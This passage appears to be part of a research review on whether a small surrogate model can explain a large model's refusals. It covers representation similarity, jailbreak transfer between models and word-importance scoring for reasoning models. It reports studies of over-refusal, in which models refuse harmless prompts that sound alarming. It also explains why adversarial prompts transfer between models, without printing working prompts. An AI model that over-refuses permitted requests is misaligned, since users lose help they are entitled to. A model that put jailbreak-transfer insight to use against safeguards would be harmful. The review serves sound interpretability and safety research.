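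A direction from a small model can also work in larger models even when much of the representation does not transfer. *VERS* (2026) studied how much models express doubt while reasoning, which is unrelated to refusal. A direction from a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reduced expressions of doubt in models with up to 235 billion. The researchers also used a tool that describes the small model's states in words and then reconstructs the states from that description. It recovered 63% of the variation in the small model's own states, but only 33% to 39% for the larger models whose states they mapped into the small model's format.

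### The same geometry with different words

Researchers can find information in a model's internal state that the model does not use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that it risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. To explain a refusal, researchers need to know which parts of the state affect the decision.

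Suppose that a map $A$ converted the small model's states into the large model's without any error. Deleting a word changes the small model's state by $\Delta z_S$ and the large one's by $A\,\Delta z_S$. If the refusal log-odds depend on how far each state lies along a readout direction $v$, the word's score in the large model is

$$\Delta\ell_T = (A\,\Delta z_S) \cdot v_T = \Delta z_S \cdot (A^{\top} v_T)$$

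The small model's score is $\Delta z_S \cdot v_S$. It is proportional to the large model's score for every possible deletion only if $A^{\top} v_T = c\,v_S$ for some number $c$. The map $A$ must therefore also match up the two models' readout directions, as Chlenski and colleagues note for classification tasks.

A steering test checks much less. Adding the small model's refusal direction $r_S$ raises the large model's log-odds whenever $(A\,r_S) \cdot v_T$ is positive, which can be true for very different readout directions.

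The earlier example of the Python process shows the difference. Suppose both models represent each version of the prompt by the same two numbers, but the small model's refusal log-odds equal the first number and the large model's equal the second.

| Version of the prompt | Position in both models | Effect of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | (−0.5, −3.0) | |
| Without "kill" | (−2.5, −3.4) | (+2.0, +0.4) |
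| Without "Python" | (−0.3, −0.5) | (−0.2, −2.5) |
| Without "process" | (−0.4, −2.0) | (−0.1, −1.0) |

The positions are identical, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. But the word with the largest effect is "kill" in the small model and "Python" in the large one.

The models can even share a refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 3) in both models and harmless ones average (−3, −3), so the difference of means is (6, 6). Adding this difference to the full prompt's representation gives (5.5, 3.0), which raises the chance of refusal from 38% to over 99% in the small model and from 5% to 95% in the large one. The small model's direction is therefore very effective at steering the large model toward refusal, but the small model's word scores still identify the wrong word.

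Safety training could produce two models with similar representations but different reasons for refusing, by changing how a model uses its representation while leaving most of it intact. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Kim and Kim trained may be an example, since they reacted to different words, but Kim and Kim did not compare their representations. The difference between sharing representations and sharing reasons also seems to matter in practice. Chlenski and colleagues found that, in question answering, models agreed only weakly on how deletions lined up with the readout direction, and Zhang and colleagues' tables of refusal words overlapped only partly.

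Low similarity doesn't prove that the reasons differ either. A third model could multiply the second number by ten and, like the small model, base its log-odds on the first. Its word scores would be the same as the small model's, but the nearest neighbour of the full prompt would be the version without "kill" instead of the one without "process", so the neighbour overlap would be lower. This is a real possibility, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that for some prediction models, theory determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some distances more than others.

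Similarity is therefore a reason to test a surrogate. If the target is an open model, a researcher could use similarity on borderline requests to decide which small model to try first. Neither this comparison nor mapping a direction is possible with a closed target, because both require its internal states. The test itself compares the effects of the same deletions in both models and needs only their outputs. If the scores disagree, high neighbour overlap or a successful steering experiment is no reason to trust the surrogate.

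## What the transfer of adversarial prompts shows

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, makes a chat model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some adversarial prompts that work on one model also work on others. This transfer would support using a small model's importance scores to explain a large model's refusals if it showed that the models rely on the same features of a prompt, as people often assume it does.

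The inference comes from older research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change that a person would barely notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers trained on similar data learn similar brittle patterns. These patterns help predict the label, but a slight change to the image can disturb them. The same change should then cause errors in any other classifier that uses the patterns in a similar way.

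### The link between transfer and importance

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how a small change made for one model affects another. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's error, which list how fast the error rises as each number in the input increases. Of all changes of a small length $\varepsilon$, the one that raises the surrogate's error most points along $g_S$. Its effect on the target's error is approximately

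$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A change made for the target itself would have an effect of $\varepsilon \lVert g_T \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the greatest possible effect that carries over.

Adversarial prompts and gradient-based importance scores both come from gradients, so transfer is indirect evidence about the scores. But some transfer is possible even when the most important word differs between models. In the earlier example of the Python process, suppose that each model's word scores were its gradient, (2.0, −0.2, −0.1) for the small model and (0.4, −2.5, −1.0) for the large one. "Kill" matters most in the small model and "Python" in the large one, but the cosine between the gradients is about 0.26, so a change made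 for the small model would have about a quarter of the greatest possible effect on the large one.

Transfer also depends on $\lVert g_T \rVert$, the target's own sensitivity. A target with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 changes by $2\varepsilon$, while one with a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.9 changes by only $1.8\varepsilon$. A fragile target can therefore seem to share features with many surrogates. When Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers on handwritten eights and nines, changes made for most other models also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees. One tree's rule was whether a single pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. This transfer had more to do with the tree's fragile rule than with any reasoning the models shared.

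In experiments on small models, adversarial examples tended to transfer better when the cosine between the models' gradients was higher. Demontis and colleagues found this correlation both for the digits and for a malware detector whose inputs were yes-or-no features of Android apps. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) varied the cosine directly by training 16 pairs of small image classifiers. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the eight pairs trained to have parallel gradients and 17% for the eight trained to have perpendicular ones.

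### Why the link is weaker for text

The formula holds only for small changes, or for models that are nearly linear. Suppose a change of size $t$ raises the surrogate's error by $t$ and the target's by $t^2/2$. The target's gradient is zero at $t = 0$, so the formula predicts no transfer. This prediction is nearly right at $t = 0.1$, where the target's error rises by 0.005, but wrong at $t = 4$, where the target's error rises by 8, twice as much as the surrogate's.

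Large changes can transfer between image classifiers even when the classifiers' gradients are not aligned. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular for most images, yet adversarial images still transferred. It attributes this partly to closely matching decision boundaries, where a classifier's answer switches from one label to another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the boundaries of different types of model lie close together in arbitrary directions, including the direction from one ordinary image to another of a different class. A change that goes far enough past one model's boundary will therefore probably cross the other's. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that whether a single example transfers depends only on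 whether the target's boundary runs between the original input and the altered one.

Changes to text are rarely small in this sense. Replacing a word swaps one embedding for another with no intermediate steps, and many adversarial prompts reword the whole request or add text around it. Two language models also usually have different embeddings, often of different lengths, so one can't simply take the cosine between their gradients. The closest equivalent for text is to make the same edits to the prompt for both models and compare the effects. Attribution fidelity does this for deletions.

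Even perfect transfer would reveal little about what happens inside the models, since two networks can compute the same outputs from different representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every change to the input transfers perfectly between such networks. Their leave-one-out scores are also identical, since deleting a token is a change to the input. That conclusion depends on every change having the same effect in both networks, but a transfer experiment tests only changes selected because they worked on one of them.

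### Transfer between language models

Angell and colleagues measured transfer between the 20 open models in their similarity study. These models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from a fixed public benchmark that alters each of 313 harmful requests in 33 ways, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

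The researchers measured a prompt's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten answers. They counted the prompt as a success on the target model if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they calculated how often a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. This figure would be 50% if strength on the source were unrelated to success on the target, and 100% if every successful prompt had been stronger than every failed one. They then compared the figure with the two models' neighbour overlap on the 10,000 harmless prompts.

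No highly similar pair in this sample showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity predicted little. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 distinct pairs, three of which consist of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and none of which pairs a small surrogate with a large target. The researchers also measured similarity at the model depth where it best predicted transfer, which may make the relation look stronger than it would in new data. In a further experiment, raising the similarity of two models also raised transfer between them.

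*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that model family explains part of this pattern. The study compared model similarity with how well prompts made for one model transferred to others, using four measures of similarity and three groups of related models. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.57 to 0.91 within groups but −0.30 to −0.69 between groups, where more similar pairs tended to have less transfer. If related models are both more similar and more prone to share weaknesses, pooling all pairs can produce a positive correlation that does not hold for a surrogate from another developer. The two studies used different prompts and measured transfer differently, so the negative correlations may not apply to Angell and colleagues' benchmark.

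A more controlled experiment shows how much models can differ even when they share training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 base models with about 1 billion parameters, three trained on each of 25 datasets. They made two chat models from each base model, using the same safety training examples in a different order, for a total of 150. They recorded how often each chat model failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts from public test sets. The table shows the average correlation between two models' rates, corrected for sampling noise.

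| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate base models | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the base model | 0.779 |

Sharing the data made little difference when the base models came from separate training runs. Of the prompts that one model failed to refuse in at least 90% of attempts, 75% reached the same rate in another model if the two shared a base model, 61% if they shared only the data, and 59% if they shared neither. Small and large models in a family usually come from separate runs too, so the same data and safety training may not give them the same weaknesses. However, Chang and colleagues tested no model above 1 billion parameters.

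Even the correlation of 0.779 overstates how alike unrelated models are, because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the most effective wordings. On 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate and remove the average effect of each wording and each request. The gap in correlation between models with the same base model and models that shared only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, models that shared only the data correlated at no more than about 0.48 on what remained. Angell and colleagues' benchmark also repeats requests and alterations many times, so some of the transfer they measured probably reflects prompts that work on almost any model.

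Labelling errors may weaken the experiment. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so it put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while an audit suggested 28%. In hand labels for four of the models, those with the same base model still agreed more closely with each other.

### Inferring shared reasons from transfer

A successful transfer shows that two models share at least one weakness, but not that they rank the words of a prompt in the same order. Neither Angell and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues compared word scores. Zhang and colleagues compared them for refusals and found only partial overlap between models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an input that draws a source model's attention away from the harmful words often fails to do so in the target model. In those cases, the source's importance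 scores for the altered prompt would be a poor guide to the target's.

The shared weakness may also have little to do with how the models read ordinary prompts. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace some weaknesses to the way networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions then overlap, and activating one concept changes the reading of others:

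$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is how active concept $i$ is and $v_i$ its direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a concept of danger has an activity of 3, and three unrelated concepts each have an activity of 4 and an overlap of −0.2 with it. The reading for danger falls from 3 to 0.6, although the prompt is as dangerous as before.

In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that adversarial transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike. They tested artificial tasks and image classifiers, so it is uncertain how far this similarity explains the transfer of adversarial prompts. If it does, such prompts would exploit combinations of concepts that ordinary text rarely contains, and word scores from ordinary prompts would not reveal those combinations.

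Shared weaknesses can depend on the training method as well as the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that brittle patterns are useful mainly to image models trained the same way, and that adversarial images hardly transfer between models trained on labels and models trained by comparing images. Chat models mostly learn by similar methods, so they could share such weaknesses without agreeing on which words make a request dangerous.

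Failed transfer is equally weak evidence that two models refuse for different reasons. Suppose two models have identical word scores, but one starts with refusal log-odds of +2 and the other with +5. A change to the prompt that lowers both by 3 cuts the first model's chance of refusal from 88% to 27%, but the second's only from 99% to 88%. The prompt appears not to transfer, even though it had the same effect on both models' log-odds.

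Wertheizer and colleagues found a case of low transfer that did not depend on low similarity. They trained a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, to represent them differently from how another model does, and to keep its other answers unchanged. The success rate of prompts made for other models fell from 36% to about 1%. When they left out the training that reduced similarity, the rate fell to zero, but over-refusal on a standard test rose by 32 percentage points. That version resisted the prompts because it refused far more, so its resistance doesn't show which words it reacted to.

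Two models can use the same parts of an input even when small changes do not transfer between them. In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to have gradients almost perpendicular to those of a reference model, which greatly reduced transfer. In the three pictures they show, importance heat maps still highlighted similar regions, such as a dog's face. Three pictures are little evidence, but the result is mathematically possible because many importance scores discard the direction of a gradient. If a word's gradient is (3, 0) in one model and (0, 3) in another, the gradients are perpendicular, but a score equal to the gradient's length is 3 in both.

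## Whether larger models that reason refuse for the same reasons

People most want to explain the refusals of large models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer and may have separate safety filters. The best evidence on trigger words comes from much smaller models. Zhang and colleagues tested none above 27 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3 has 685 billion.

### Size within a model family

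Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, compared how 16 models word their refusals. They sent each model 200 harmful requests and had GPT-5.5 label the refusals for features such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. On average, the rates of these features differed by 2.4 percentage points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and by 8.7 points between Qwen3 8B and 32B. Qwen3 32B apologised in 61% of its refusals, compared with 14% for Qwen3 8B.

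The Llama difference may be just noise. When the researchers sent 138 of the requests to 13 of the models a second time, the rates differed from the first round by 3.04 points on average. Some features are also rare in every model, which lowers the average difference between any two. More importantly, these figures measure the style of refusals, not what triggers them.

*Think Before Refusal* compares model sizes in a more controlled way. The researchers trained 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on the same 1,800 ordinary requests with answers and 200 harmful requests with refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that sound alarming that the Llama models answered after this training.

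| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74 | 74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 29 |

In all three generations, the 70-billion-parameter model refused more harmless prompts than the small one, even though both were trained on the same refusals. A small surrogate can therefore underestimate how often a large model over-refuses. The two models may still rank words in the same order, since a lower threshold for refusing in the large model would also explain its extra refusals.

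Larger models also seem to learn shallow triggers. Kim and Kim found the effect of stock refusal statements in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they inspected individual words only in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Safety training can affect refusals far more than size does. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave several versions of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different safety training. On three tests of harmless prompts, the original refused 1.7% of prompts on average, a version fine-tuned on safe responses refused 48.7%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning refused 74.3%. Although all three have the same size and architecture, the original would be a very poor guide to what the others refuse.

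A shared family name is therefore only limited evidence that two models refuse for the same reasons. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports stability within families, but it covers so few generations per family that the result for over-refusal was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the same audit, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that DeepSeek built on a Qwen model complied with 29.7% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, while Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 0.16%.

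The wording of refusals has also changed over time. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77%. Measuring refusal by the probability of "I'm sorry" would mean tracking a phrase that newer models hardly use. These findings do not show whether newer models respond to the same trigger words as small ones.

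### How written reasoning changes a word's effect

A reasoning model writes a text $r$, often a long one, before its answer. The prompt $x$ affects the answer directly and also through this text:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

Removing a word can change the reasoning a model writes, the answer it gives after that reasoning, or both. Suppose a model reasoning about the Python process interprets the request as either violent or technical. The figures below are invented.

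| Version of the prompt | Chance of alarmed reasoning | Refusal after alarmed reasoning | Refusal after calm reasoning | Overall refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |
| Without "kill" | 5% | 85% | 4% | 8% |

The word "kill" raises the chance of refusal by 31 percentage points, almost entirely by changing the reasoning the model writes. When the word is deleted from the prompt but the reasoning is kept fixed, the effect is only 5 points after alarmed reasoning and 1 point after calm reasoning.

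Reasoning also rules out the measure of refusal that takes the least compute, which is the probability that an answer opens with a refusal token. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to begin with words like "Okay" or "Alright" whether or not they go on to refuse. A researcher has to let the model finish reasoning and then check whether the answer is a refusal. Since the reasoning varies between runs, a single run gives the refusal log-odds for only one of many possible reasoning texts, even if the provider returns log-probabilities.

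The same model can refuse different prompts depending on whether it reasons first. In *Think Before Refusal*, five ordinary chat models answered more of the safe XSTest prompts when asked to explain each request before answering it. The share answered rose from 52% to 68% for Gemma 7B and from 87% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the five complied with more than 2% of the harmful prompts either way. Kim and Kim found that a cue to think step by step made small and mixed differences, so the effect is unreliable. Li and colleagues compared four models with reasoning on and off and found an average difference of 2.0 points, but again they measured only the style of refusals to harmful requests.

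Some evidence suggests that models settle on refusing before they begin to reason, which would make the reasoning matter less for word scores. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared the internal states of four reasoning models in runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in compliance. The states differed clearly between the two groups at the first generated token, became more similar during the reasoning, and separated again towards the end. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions to call a software tool. They could often predict the decision from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the decision by altering that state, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

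However, an early difference in internal states between requests a model refuses and those it answers does not necessarily mean that the model has already decided. The refused requests are mostly more dangerous, so the states could differ because of the topic alone. In a medical model studied in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests that it later refused and none of 20 harmless ones. But the same signs appeared for unsafe requests that it went on to answer, and signs of refusal mostly emerged only once it was writing. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that refusal in one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model depends on both its internal activations and its written reasoning. A word can therefore trigger signs of a safety concern without determining whether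 the model refuses, and a surrogate that answers immediately misses whatever the reasoning adds.

### Scoring words while keeping the reasoning fixed

Liu, Sun and colleagues developed a token sensitivity score for reasoning models. They take a harmful request that the model refuses, replace one token with a neutral mask, and measure how the probability of the original refusal changes. The model does not write new reasoning. It receives the reasoning $r$ from the original run:

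$$\text{TSS}(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big[ \log P(y_t \mid \tilde x^{(i)}, r, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \Big] \right|$$

Here $\tilde x^{(i)}$ is the prompt with token $i$ masked, $A$ is the set of positions in the final refusal, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. If masking a token lowers the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens from −0.2 to −0.7, the token's score is 0.5. Scoring a prompt of $L$ tokens takes $L + 1$ runs of the model, which generates no new text. The researchers repeat this for three formats of the prompt, with and without the markers and instructions that normally surround it, and average the results.

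Keeping the reasoning fixed saves compute and avoids random variation from generating new reasoning, but the score then leaves out the word's effect on the reasoning. In the example above, it would miss at least 26 of the 31 points. The reasoning also often restates the request. If it contains "The user wants to kill a process", the word "kill" stays in the model's context even after the researchers mask it in the prompt.

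The score also depends on how a refusal is worded, not only on the decision to refuse. If a refusal reads "I can't help with counterfeit money", masking "counterfeit" in the prompt could make that word less likely in the answer and so produce a high score, even if the model would refuse just as firmly in other words. Like attention weights, the score has no sign, because the formula takes the absolute value.

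Liu, Sun and colleagues used the scores to improve training, which tests the scores indirectly. For each harmful request, they took the highest-scoring tokens, up to 15 or half the request, whichever was fewer, and had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing them. They added these harmless requests, with helpful answers, to the safety training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts, averaged over three tests of 100 prompts each.

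| How the researchers chose the tokens | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| No added requests | 48.7% |
| At random | 35.3% |
| By gradient | 34.3% |
| By attention | 32.7% |
| By token sensitivity score | 28.0% |

Choosing tokens at random achieved about two thirds of the improvement, which is not very surprising because a random half of a short request will often include its alarming words. The sensitivity score did best, but the comparison is only modest evidence that it finds the right tokens. Masking two or three neighbouring tokens together made the results worse, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may miss triggers of several tokens.

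A second experiment tested whether the high-scoring words cause over-refusal. The researchers took 150 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless counterpart to each that kept its high-scoring words. The version of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers' own training method cut refusals of the harmless prompts to 32.7% and hardly changed resistance to the harmful ones. So a model that reasons can still refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous. But the experiment doesn't show that the high-scoring words in particular were responsible, because the ordinary version also refused most harmless prompts in standard tests, and there was no control group of harmless requests built around low-scoring words.

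*Think Before Refusal* tested whether reasoning makes a model depend less on alarming words. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, one of which learned to reflect on a harmful request before refusing it. Replacing words such as "kill" with neutral ones such as "love" had less effect on refusal in the version that reflected.

The paper describes the five prompts in this analysis as safe XSTest prompts, but the published examples include "How to kill a person?" and a request for help with making cocaine. The result therefore applies more to justified refusals than to over-refusals. A smaller effect could also mean that the word now influences the response indirectly, through the reflection.

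A surrogate could score a large reasoning model's refusal in the same way, by taking the large model's reasoning and answer as given. This would extend AttriBoT's method, but it would have the same gap as the token sensitivity score. It is usually impossible for closed models because, as Yang and colleagues note, their developers do not release the unaltered reasoning.

### Refusals that come from a separate filter

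Some refusals come from a separate classifier, which providers can run to block a request before the chat model answers it or to block the answer afterwards. In the study by Li and colleagues, 2% of requests ended in an error message indicating that a safety filter had blocked them. This is an average over 16 models, so the share may be higher for some providers.

If a filter blocks a prompt with probability $b$ and the model refuses the remaining cases with probability $m$, the user sees a refusal with probability

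$$P = b + (1 - b)\,m$$

Suppose a filter blocks 60% of requests that contain a certain chemical's name and none of those without it, while the chat model refuses 5% of the requests that reach it, with or without the name. Deleting the name lowers the observed refusal rate from 62% to 5%. A surrogate that matched the chat model perfectly would still give the name a score of zero, because the name doesn't change how often the chat model itself refuses.

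An error message reveals that the filter blocked the request, but a provider could instead return a polite sentence that looks like an ordinary refusal. Deletion tests on the whole service would still identify the words that cause the refusal, whichever component reacted to them. A classifier trained on the service's observed refusals, like the classifiers of Pu and colleagues, would also learn from the filter's decisions, while a small chat model would not.

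### The cost of testing a closed model directly

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) scores words using only a model's outputs, by comparing the distribution of outputs for different versions of a prompt. For refusals, this means comparing two refusal rates.

The number of answers needed per version follows from a standard formula:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

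Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the refusal rates with and without the word. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Near a refusal rate of 50%, each product in the numerator is about 0.25, so detecting a 10-point difference requires 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 answers per version. Detecting a 30-point difference requires about 44.

A 30-word prompt has 31 versions, the original plus one for each word. Testing all 30 words at the 5% level produces 1.5 false alarms on average if none of them matters. The stricter rows in the table correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of words tested.

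| Words tested | Calls for a 10-point effect | Calls for a 30-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 12,152 | 1,364 |
| A shortlist of 5 | 2,352 | 264 |
| All 30, stricter | 24,614 | 2,728 |
| A shortlist of 5, stricter | 3,504 | 390 |

With a reasoning model, every call also includes the cost of the reasoning.

The amount of sampling needed depends as much on the prompt as on the number of words. If a word raises the refusal log-odds from −1 to +1, the refusal rate rises from 27% to 73%, and about 15 answers per version are enough to detect the change. If a word raises the log-odds from +3 to +5, the rate rises only from 95% to 99%, and detecting the change takes about 245 answers per version. Sampling is therefore most practical for prompts that the target model refuses about half the time.

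A surrogate model's shortlist of words is most useful when the prompt is long, the target returns only text, and one or two words have a large effect. It saves much less on a short prompt. For a ten-word prompt and a 30-point effect, it reduces calls from 484 to 264.

The saving comes with a risk of missing the decisive word. If the word is on the shortlist with probability $s$, the chance of finding it is $0.8\,s$. In AttriBoT's question-answering test, a small model's shortlist contained 85% of the unusually important sentences. If shortlists worked as well for refusals, the chance of finding the word would be 68%, but nobody knows whether small models do that well for large models that reason.

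Someone with many refusals to explain could check the surrogate's shortlist without extra calls by testing every word in the first 20 prompts and counting how often the shortlist included the target's most influential word. If it usually did, they could test only the shortlisted words from then on, and each later prompt would need 1,100 fewer calls for a 30-point effect. Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate, since finding the word on the shortlist in 17 of them would give a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%.

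The surrogate should also do better than a person who picks the five most alarming words. This is a hard test because people can guess many triggers without running a model, as Zhang and colleagues' list of harm-related words showed. A surrogate is useful on prompts where the trigger is a word that nobody would suspect.
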